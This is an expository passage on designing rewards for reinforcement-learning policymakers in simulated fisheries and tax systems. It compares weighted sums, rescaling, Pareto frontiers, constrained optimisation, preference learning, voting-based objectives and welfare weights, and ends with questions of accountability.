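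The weights can be restated, using the same numbers, as trade-offs that a regulator could dispute. One percentage point of the unfished stock is 0.051 units, or about 10% of the most that fishers can earn. With all weights at 1, the policymaker should therefore accept a loss of 10% of that maximum revenue to raise the worst-off stock by one point, but only 2% to raise the Jain index by 0.01.

These rates also change from one simulation to the next. In the scarce fishery, the unfished stock is about 2.8 units, so the policymaker's penalty for losing a species is 2.8 instead of 5.1. The penalty is therefore smaller in the fishery where extinction is a real danger. Dividing each shortfall by the unfished stock would remove this difference.

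In the larger simulation, with 12 fishers and 12 buyer classes, the unfished stock should be about 7.6 units, while the fishers' average revenue still cannot exceed about 0.5. The stock then counts for half as much again, although every weight is still 1. The results moved in the direction one would expect. The shortfall shrank by 19.3% relative to the market, against 15.3% in the smaller fishery, and fishers lost 11.2% of their welfare instead of 7.4%. (The larger fishery also had six species instead of four, which may explain part of the difference.)

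Adding a fifth term can change the balance among the first four. When Danassis and colleagues added the penalty for moving prices away from equilibrium, also with a weight of 1, the worst-off stock went from 28.7% below its unfished level to 33.6% below. The market's figure is 34%, so the new term removed nearly all of the improvement. The researchers write that it did not significantly affect the original objectives, which is hard to reconcile with that row of their table. The units may again be the reason. Equilibrium prices in this fishery are around 0.6, so setting a single price 50% too high lowers the policymaker's reward by about 0.3, slightly more than the 0.28 that the stock term had gained.

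Even a correct exchange rate describes only what the policymaker should do, because training can stop short of the best policy. By these estimates, the equal-weights policymaker raised the sum of the four terms by about 0.18 over the market, while the version trained on noisy efforts and valuations raised it by about 0.3. An observer therefore couldn't work out the weights from what the policymaker did.

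### Rescaling and its trap

Designers often try to get rid of the units by rescaling each term to run from 0 to 1 before they apply the weights:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This puts every term on the same scale, but the designer has to choose the "lowest" and "highest" values. One choice is the range the formulas allow, which for eight people is 1/8 to 1 for the Jain index and about −5.06 to 0 for the stock penalty. Another is the range across the policies tried so far.

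With equal weights, a rise of 0.001 in the Jain index is worth 0.006 units of fish under the formulas' ranges and 0.2 units, or 4% of the unfished stock, under the ranges in the table above. The second rate is about 35 times the first, and it is absurd because most of the 0.002 range in the Jain index is probably noise from training, given that the fairness-only policymaker scored below the market on fairness. Rescaling makes this noise count as much as the whole difference in fish stocks.

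The range also depends on which policies the designer tried. The lowest revenue in the fishery comes from the buyers-only policymaker, which cut fishers' revenue by 73%. No regulator would adopt that policy, but dropping it shrinks the revenue range from 0.36 to 0.17, so the same loss of revenue counts more than twice as much even though the weights haven't changed.

A safer method is to fix the endpoints before training, choosing ones that mean something outside the simulation, such as a collapsed stock and the stock that supports the largest catch. The designer can then publish the resulting exchange rates in ordinary units, such as percent of revenue per point of stock.

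### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

A designer who adjusts a weight by trial and error may see nothing happen for a long time, and then see everything change at once. Among the invented fishery policies, B won with a welfare weight of 1 and A won with a weight of 3. With a weight of w on welfare and 1 on the other two goals, their rewards are

A: 0.70w + 0.40

B: 0.55w + 0.70

B wins at every w below 2, and A wins at every w above 2. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.9 has no effect, while raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the stock penalty from −0.15 to −0.40. No weight gives an intermediate result because no intermediate policy is available.

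On a graph with one goal on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving the line as far outwards as possible while it still touches an available outcome. If that outcome is at a corner of the frontier, the edge of the available outcomes, the line can tilt quite far before it touches a different one. If the frontier is a smooth outward curve, the outcome shifts gradually as the line tilts.

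Some policies on the Pareto frontier never maximise the weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the three policies from the generalised Gini example give two fishing villages incomes of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None of the policies dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. If the first village has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two sums is always 5 or more, so no weights select (4, 4). That policy lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line that joins the other two. If it gave (6, 6) instead, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum at every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

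Other formulas can pick policies in the dent. The Chebyshev rule measures how far each village falls short of an ideal point, here (10, 10), and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With both weights set to 1, the policies' largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so the rule picks (4, 4).

### A test with treasure

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much of a frontier weighted sums miss. In their first test, a submarine looks for treasure on the sea floor. It loses one point for each step, and the more valuable treasures are further away, so it must trade off treasure against time. The frontier has ten solutions and curves inwards.

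They trained policies with the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, using 11 weightings for each, from all the weight on one goal to all of it on the other in steps of 0.1. They compared both methods with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the goals separate and learns many trade-offs in a single run. The last column shows hypervolume, a common measure of quality. It is the area between the solutions found and a fixed, poor reference point.

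| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| The true frontier | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the furthest. With Shah and Jeewa's discounted scores for these two, the best policy takes one step to the nearest treasure when the treasure weight is below about 0.30, and about 19 steps to the furthest when it is above. Eleven weightings could therefore produce only two answers, however well the training worked. The hypervolume barely reflects this failure, because two of the ten solutions are enough to reach 97% of the maximum.

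The Chebyshev rule could in principle select the solutions in the dent, but it found only one of them in a typical run. This is partly because reinforcement learning adds up returns step by step, and the largest of several shortfalls does not add up that way. Shah and Jeewa note that the method is not guaranteed to end at a Pareto-optimal policy. Both methods also found some solutions during training and lost them later.

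In the second test, a program collects three kinds of shapes in four connected rooms, and nobody knows the true frontier. From 64 weightings, the weighted sum produced 12 to 14 different solutions and the Chebyshev rule 9 to 11. These are ranges because the paper's text and table disagree. Most of the training runs therefore repeated a solution or found nothing useful. The weighted sum had the higher hypervolume this time, 71 against 49, so a more flexible formula is not always better. Pareto Q-learning was not competitive because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and this task has too many of them.

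These puzzles are small and include no people who adapt, and an economy may have a smoother frontier. But they suggest one more reason why JUSTICE's hundred weightings could end in only 22 policies: evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced outcomes.

### Fair on average or fair in each run

The case against weighted sums looks weaker if a policymaker can choose between policies at random. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Lotteries like this fill in any part of the frontier that curves inward. If lotteries are acceptable and the designer cares only about average returns, every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

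As in the FairDICE example, weights alone cannot make the policymaker choose a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), because all three options score 5 at equal weights. At any other weights, one of the lopsided outcomes scores highest.

A fairness index brings out a deeper problem, because it is not linear. The index of the average incomes is generally different from the average of the index:

| Policy | Average total income | Average Jain index of each run | Jain index of average incomes |
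|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always (4, 4) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the reward is total income plus w times the Jain index. If the designer calculates the index for each run, (4, 4) scores 8 + w and the coin toss scores 10 + 0.5w, so (4, 4) wins when w is above 4. A separate fairness term can therefore select an outcome that no weights on the two incomes could select. If the designer calculates the index from average incomes, the coin toss scores 10 + w and wins at every weight. The same formula and weight can therefore favor different policies, depending on how the designer calculates the index.

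In the submarine example, one of the solutions that the weighted sum missed takes five steps and brings back a small treasure, worth about 2.0 after discounting. A lottery that goes for the furthest treasure 41% of the time, and the nearest one otherwise, has the same average time penalty and an average treasure of 8.1. The lottery is much better for someone with hundreds of submarines, but the averages hide the 41% of trips that take 19 steps, which make it useless to a captain who has to be back within five.

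A simulation can run a tax schedule thousands of times, but a country lives through it once. If a policy ruins one region or another with equal probability, the regions' average incomes across runs may be perfectly equal even though each run is very unequal. A designer who wants each run to be fair has to calculate the fairness index for each run and report how it varies, as well as its average.

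### Goals that no step-by-step reward can rank

Some goals cannot be written as a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved this for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. They considered goals that combine the expected returns of several such rewards, and showed that a single reward can rank every policy in the same order as such a goal only if the goal is a weighted sum of those returns or is equivalent to one.

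Their proof rules out several goals that a fisheries law might well contain, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy already meets:

| Goal | What it might mean in a fishery |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Compare policies by fish stock, and use income only to break ties |
| Maximin | Judge a policy by the fisher with the lowest return |
| Counting targets | Prefer the policy that meets more of the legal targets |
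| Constraint | Maximise income while keeping the stock above a limit |

Suppose each action pays one of two fishers. Under maximin, the better choice depends on who has earned less so far, and a reward based only on the present cannot account for that.

A second theorem concerns risk. Someone might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this caution with a curve that flattens as returns grow. Skalse and Abate show that no change to the step-by-step reward can apply such a curve to the total return across all possible histories, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. A regulator who would accept a smaller average catch to avoid a disastrous decade therefore cannot express that preference just by adjusting the reward at each step.

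These results are about ranking all policies. For any single policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward makes it optimal. But a designer who already knew the right policy would not need to train one. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in a complex setting rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect ones correctly. Their theorem is consistent with the earlier result that the best policy for generalised Gini welfare always maximises some weighted sum, because the weights that make that policy optimal may still put the others in the wrong order.

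The limits are considerably weaker if the reward can depend on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple construction for this. If a designer can put a value on every possible history, the reward for each step can be the change in that value, and the rewards then add up to the value of the whole history. The AI Economist uses the same method when it rewards its planner with the change in equality × productivity. That product is far from linear, but it depends only on the coins that workers currently hold.

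Even this requires preferences of a certain kind. Bowling and colleagues list four standard axioms of rational choice that the construction needs, and a fifth about timing that makes a reward based only on the latest step possible. Reasonable regulators could break at least three of the four:

- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of outcomes, even if the verdict is a tie. A regulator may be unable to say whether a lost species is worse than a lost town. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let experts answer "incomparable" and learn several rewards from their answers instead of one.
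- Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, cannot change which is better. It follows that a regulator who is indifferent between giving the only licence to Ann and giving it to Bob must also be indifferent to tossing a coin for it. Many people would think the coin toss fairer.
- Continuity means that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always acceptable for a gain. A regulator who refuses any added risk of extinction, however tiny, in return for higher income breaks it.

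### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities that people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to mislead thieves. The researchers also say that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover it.

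In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse that last point. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single numbers, but not the reverse. As examples of what a single reward can miss, they cite outcomes in the dents of a frontier, which no weights favour, and strict priorities. They also warn that maximising one number without limit is dangerous. They compare Silver and colleagues' imagined agent, which earns a point for every round pebble and ends up founding a pebble-collecting corporation, to the thought experiment in which a machine turns all available resources into paperclips.

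The two groups are partly arguing about different claims. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that their hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing one goal, which is a separate matter from whether a reward can represent every goal. An animal could become clever by chasing food even if no number could represent what a fisheries ministry wants. Silver and colleagues' remark about risk is also easier to defend than it might seem from Skalse and Abate's theorem, because their definition of an environment lets what the agent receives depend on its whole history.

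For economic policy, the practical arguments of Vamplew and colleagues are stronger than the mathematical one. A government's priorities change. A policymaker trained only on the combined score has no record of how its actions affected each goal, whereas one trained on each goal separately can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately. Separate scores also let a reviewer see what a different trade-off would have produced. Finally, the engineers who write the reward are usually not the people who should decide how much income a fish stock is worth.

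Someone still has to make that decision when the scores are kept separate. Vamplew and colleagues' own scheme learns a set of policies and then selects one with a utility function, which still has to rank them. But the people choosing can compare actual outcomes, such as 7% less revenue for a stock 5.5 points higher, instead of guessing what a weight of 1 will do.

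## Who sets the weights, and what can replace them

Somebody has to decide whether a fish stock 5.5 percentage points higher is worth giving up 7% of the fishers' revenue. Danassis and colleagues leave that decision to the designer, who can look for good policies by tuning the parameters in simulation. Simulation makes most sense where real trials would be slow or harmful. For example, testing a low weight on conservation in a real fishery could cause the cod stock to collapse.

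Simulation runs can't settle how to trade off fishers' welfare against fish stocks. The designer decides by adjusting the weights until the results look right, and the published weights don't show which results the designer rejected. That judgement also depends on the simulator. A designer who raises the weight on fish stocks until the simulated cod recover has tuned it to simulated fishers who pay nothing for fuel and never quit.

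### Choosing from a frontier

A regulator can take the decision away from the designer by asking for a set of policies, like the 22 from JUSTICE, and letting officials or the public choose. With two goals, the choice can be fairly orderly because the policies form a line from most fish to most income. If each official has a favourite point on the line and likes policies less the further they are from that point, the middle official's favourite beats every other policy in a two-way vote.

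With three goals there is no such line, and majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose one official ranks three policies A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

Whoever draws up the set also limits the choice, as JUSTICE's designers did when they left fairness out of the goals.

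### Inferring the trade-off from comparisons

People who cannot name a weight can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Suppose a regulator accepts a 7% loss of revenue for 5.5 more points of stock. If the regulator trades revenue for stock at a constant rate, a point of stock must be worth at least 1.27% of revenue. If the same regulator refuses to lose 10% for 5 points, a point is worth less than 2%. A few more questions like these would narrow the range.

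People don't always answer consistently when asked which of two outcomes they prefer, so researchers usually fit a model of probabilities. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that a person prefers the first outcome at 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first outcome's value minus the second's. The model doesn't include "can't decide" as a possible answer.

Drago and colleagues extend the model to make room. They show an expert two complete simulated histories and accept four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They assume that the expert has a hidden score for each goal in each history. With d goals, let δ₁ to δ_d be the differences between the two histories' scores. Each answer then gets a number:

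- first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γ · √d · (standard deviation of the differences) + β

An answer's probability is e raised to the power of its number, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four answers. The parameters α and β reflect how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how much conflict between goals bothers the expert. The standard deviation is large when one history is much better for income and the other much better for fish. The table uses two goals and invented settings (α = 0.5, β = 0, γ = 0.5).

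| Difference in income and fish scores | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 88% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |

A program then searches for the hidden scores that make the expert's answers most probable. Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the predicted answers. If the program finds the best fit, quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound.

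Finding the best fit is hard. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, any model that treats the four answers sensibly loses convexity, the property that would guarantee a simple search finds the best fit. If the search gets stuck short of the best fit, its error bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two goals, they give a procedure that avoids this.

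The guarantees also weaken as goals are added. With two goals, comparisons determine the separate scores, but not which goal each score belongs to or how large the conflict between the goals is. Any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned scores then also maximises some weighted sum of the true ones. With three goals, infinitely many sets of scores fit the answers equally well. Policies trained with nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal, but those trained with lopsided weights may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. The fishery's reward has four goals, and Drago and colleagues concede that the guarantees lose their force beyond three.

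The plain sum of the learned scores is the only quantity that comparisons always determine. Unlike most equal weightings, it already reflects how the expert trades off fish against income. The scores have no units of their own, so if the expert's clear preferences respond twice as strongly to fish as to income, the learned fish scores come out on twice the scale. A regulator who wants a different point on the frontier still has to choose weights.

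The method also assumes a single expert. If a ministry pooled answers from a trawler owner and a marine biologist, the program could treat their disagreement as one person's indecision. Drago and colleagues illustrate the method only on a small grid puzzle, so nobody yet knows how many comparisons an economic policy would need.

### Putting the policy to a vote

A designer can also train a program to win votes instead of giving it a list of goals. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with an investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players put as many of their coins as they like into a shared fund, which grows by 60%, and the program decides how to divide it.

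As with the flower pool, the program trained on virtual players that imitated real ones. In pilot games, a player's payout relative to their starting coins best predicted their vote, so the virtual players voted on that basis. The program then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most virtual votes.

To test the learned rule, groups of people played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to play again. Each rule's chance of selection equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely.

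| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid per vote | 62.4% |

The 54.5% is an average over groups with different levels of inequality. In the most unequal groups, where players started with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the learned rule won only 47.4% against that rival, which is not reliably different from a tie.

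The learned rule also paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It balanced total earnings and the Gini coefficient well, although neither was in the objective.

This system still contains a weight, but unlike an ordinary weight, it came from how pilot players voted instead of from the designer's own view. One more coin raises the relative payout of a player who started with 2 coins by 0.5, but that of a player who started with 10 by only 0.1, so a coin for the poorer player shifts the inputs to the virtual vote five times as far.

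The main danger of majority voting is that a rule can win by benefiting three players and harming the fourth. The rule trained on rational players did roughly that in unequal groups, paying mainly the poorer three. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost. The power to withhold coins protected the richest player, but many real minorities have no such power. Suppose a group votes between sharing 12 units as (3, 3, 3, 3) and as (0, 4, 4, 4). Three of the four gain from the second option, so it wins 75% of the vote. Even (0, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1) would beat the equal split, although it wastes 2.7 units.

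Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. A designer would then have to decide how much weight to give that protection relative to votes. Koster and colleagues also write that their method relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective. This is only partly true, because researchers still decide whom to sample and how to combine the votes, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic rules.

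According to the review, voting on outcomes also leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected representatives, and people who know that their choices will train a rule may act strategically to steer it. In a fishery, the voters would be today's fishers and buyers, so people who will depend on the stock in thirty years could not take part.

### Weights on people instead of goals

Public economists often put weights on people. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) start with a weight for each person, which is how much society values giving that person an extra dollar. To judge a small tax reform that leaves the budget unchanged, they multiply each person's gain or loss by that person's weight and add the results, and a positive total counts in favour of the reform.

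The weights can reflect facts that don't affect a person's utility. For example, someone from a disadvantaged background may get a higher weight than someone with the same income from a rich family. A person who would work if there were no benefits may get a lower weight than a person who cannot work.

For a flat income tax, the weights lead to a simpler version of the Saez formula that the AI Economist competed against:

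tax rate = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)

As before, e is the elasticity of income. ḡ is the average income with each person counted according to their weight, divided by the ordinary average. The table applies this to the four fishers who earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars, assuming these are their incomes under the tax, they share the revenue equally and e = 0.5.

| Whose extra dollar counts | ḡ | Tax rate |
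|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone's, in inverse proportion to income | 0.77 | 32% |
| Only the poorest fisher's | 0.40 | 55% |

This approach is appealing because anyone can argue about the first column without knowing how the tax was calculated. But the method compares only small changes, so it cannot rank two very different tax systems that both pass the test, as Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, because a learned policymaker tries very different policies during training and needs a reward that ranks them all. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher, 2021) makes the more basic objection stated in its title. If a set of weights favoured policy A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward could reproduce those comparisons.

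Saez and Stantcheva take society's preferences as given. One way to find these preferences is to infer them from existing taxes. In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, Hendren (2020) estimated the weights that would make the current US tax schedule optimal. Under these weights, a dollar of benefit to the poor counts for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. Hendren explains that the government could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into about $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. So a project that gives the rich less than that for each dollar it costs the poor does worse than a tax change.

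Inferring weights from existing tax schedules lets a designer base them on data instead of personal opinion, but the data may not justify using them. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from US taxes from 1979 through 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the moral relevance of the method or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make. Tax schedules also partly reflect lobbying and old compromises, and a planner that used their weights would carry those influences into new policies.

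A bachelor's thesis applies such weights to pollution. Kitch (2024), in *Regulating Polluting Monopolies from an Equity-Efficiency Perspective*, imagines three towns. Town A buys a product, Town B owns the monopoly that makes it, and Town C suffers the pollution. If g_A, g_B and g_C are the weights on a dollar in each town, the best price is

price = cost + damage + (g_C/g_B − 1) × damage − (g_A/g_B − 1) / k

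where cost and damage are those of one more unit, and k is the fraction by which demand falls when the price rises by 1. Suppose the cost is 4, the damage is 6 and k is 0.1. With equal weights the best price is 10. If a dollar in Town C counts 1.5 times as much as one in Town B, the price rises to 13 to reduce pollution. If Town A's dollars count 1.5 times as much instead, it falls to 5, and if both do, it is 8. (This treats cost, damage and k as constant.) Caring about fairness can therefore push a price either up or down.

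For US household electricity, Kitch used weights inferred from the income tax. The burden of high prices on poorer consumers mattered more than the distribution of pollution, which showed no clear relation to county income. The best price was up to 12.7% lower than the price that ignores distribution. Kitch cautions that weights based on income leave out other things society may care about, such as race and past exposure to pollution.

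These weights help compare people, but they don't put a value on fish stocks. Kitch's formula requires pollution damage in dollars, and a fisheries regulator would need a similar figure for each tonne of fish lost from the stock.

### A minimum stock instead of a weight

A regulator can avoid that valuation by maximising welfare while leaving at least a certain amount of fish. Rawat covers such problems under the name constrained Markov decision processes.

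An invented example shows how a limit differs from a weight. In one season, a catch of h tonnes is worth 10h − h²/10 to fishers and buyers together. Each extra tonne adds less value than the one before, and every tonne beyond 50 lowers the total. One regulator gives each tonne left in the sea a fixed weight of 2. Another gives the remaining fish no weight but requires fishers to leave at least 60 tonnes.

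With the fixed weight, more fishing raises the reward until the next tonne is worth only 2, which happens at 40 tonnes however many fish there are.

| Stock before fishing | Catch with a weight of 2 | Left | Catch with a minimum of 60 | Left | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 6 |
| 65 | 40 | 25 | 5 | 60 | 9 |
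| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | rises forever |

The two regulators both allow a catch of 40 tonnes when the stock is 100 tonnes. At a stock of 65, the fixed weight still allows 40, while the limit allows only 5. A penalty that grew steeper as the stock shrank would narrow this gap. When fish are plentiful, the limit allows the larger catch because it doesn't reward leaving more than 60 tonnes.

The last column shows how a program can learn to respect the limit. Training uses the reward

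value of the catch + λ × (tonnes left − 60)

where λ (lambda) is the multiplier. It works as a weight on the stock, but the program adjusts it after each round of training:

new λ = λ + 0.1 × (60 − tonnes left), or 0 if that is negative

Suppose the stock is 80 tonnes and λ starts at 2. The best catch is 40, which leaves the stock 20 tonnes short of the limit, so λ rises to 4. The best catch is now 30 and the shortfall is 10, so λ rises to 5, then to 5.5, and it settles at 6, where the catch is 20 and the limit holds exactly. The final multiplier also shows that lowering the minimum by one tonne would add about 6 to the value of the catch. The regulator sees this exchange rate afterwards instead of having to choose it in advance.

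With a stock of 50 tonnes, nobody can meet the 60-tonne limit, even by staying in port. The multiplier λ climbs from 2 to 7, 9.5 and 10.75, by which time fishing has stopped. The stock is still 10 tonnes short, so λ keeps rising by 1 every round. If the reward also included fairness or buyers' welfare, λ would eventually outweigh those terms without helping the fish. A designer can cap λ, but it then acts as a fixed weight again once it reaches the cap. A better option is to specify a fallback before training, such as closing the fishery until the stock is back above 60 tonnes.

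Limits have other weaknesses. Designers often apply them to the average over many simulated runs, and a stock that averages 60 tonnes could be 120 in half the runs and zero in the rest. Two limits can also conflict. If the regulator had also promised the fishers a catch of at least 10 tonnes, taking it from a stock of 65 would leave less than the 60-tonne minimum, and someone would have to decide which limit to break.

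Somebody still has to choose the number 60, and that choice is a value judgement. But biologists can say much more about how few fish are too few than about how many dollars a fish is worth.

### Who is left out, and who answers for the result

All these methods begin after someone has decided what the simulation contains. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues treat that decision as a form of power in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (2022). In their example, a program observes the size of one fish stock, sets a fishing quota and receives the catch as its reward. It would learn a different policy if it observed the wider ecosystem, or if it closed areas of sea instead of setting quotas.

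That setup leaves out the seabirds and any village that fishes for its own food. No choice of weights can help them, because the reward has no term for them that a weight could multiply. A group can also be left out by accident, as in Danassis and colleagues' formula, where the fairness term seems to cover the buyers but not the fishers.

Chapman and colleagues are particularly concerned about private companies. A firm that supplies software for climate policy could profit from how it lists the options, such as which subsidies the program may consider. Elected officials might still make the final decision, but from a list the firm had shaped.

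They also ask who is responsible if a stock collapses after a regulator follows the program's advice. To win a negligence case, a claimant would have to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. The developer could reply that the policy emerged from training and that nobody could have predicted it, while the regulator could blame the developer.

Officials who set quotas by hand can also hide their reasons, and Chapman and colleagues accept that human decisions may raise similar problems. A written reward is better in one respect, because a court can examine a formula but not an official's unstated reasons. This helps only if the formula is complete, and the *TaxAI* paper, for instance, gives no values for the two weights in its mixed objective.

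Chapman and colleagues recommend using interviews, surveys and mapping to involve resource-dependent communities while the problem is still being defined. They also want open data and software, audits by the people affected, and collaboration with environmental lawyers to clarify who is liable.

Their call for records of how developers tuned and trained a program matters most when a designer has set the weights by trial and error. The final weights reveal little about that process, but the rejected runs show which outcomes the designer found unacceptable. If officials also had to sign the run they chose, the record for the scarce fishery would show who had accepted a stock 82% below its unfished level.
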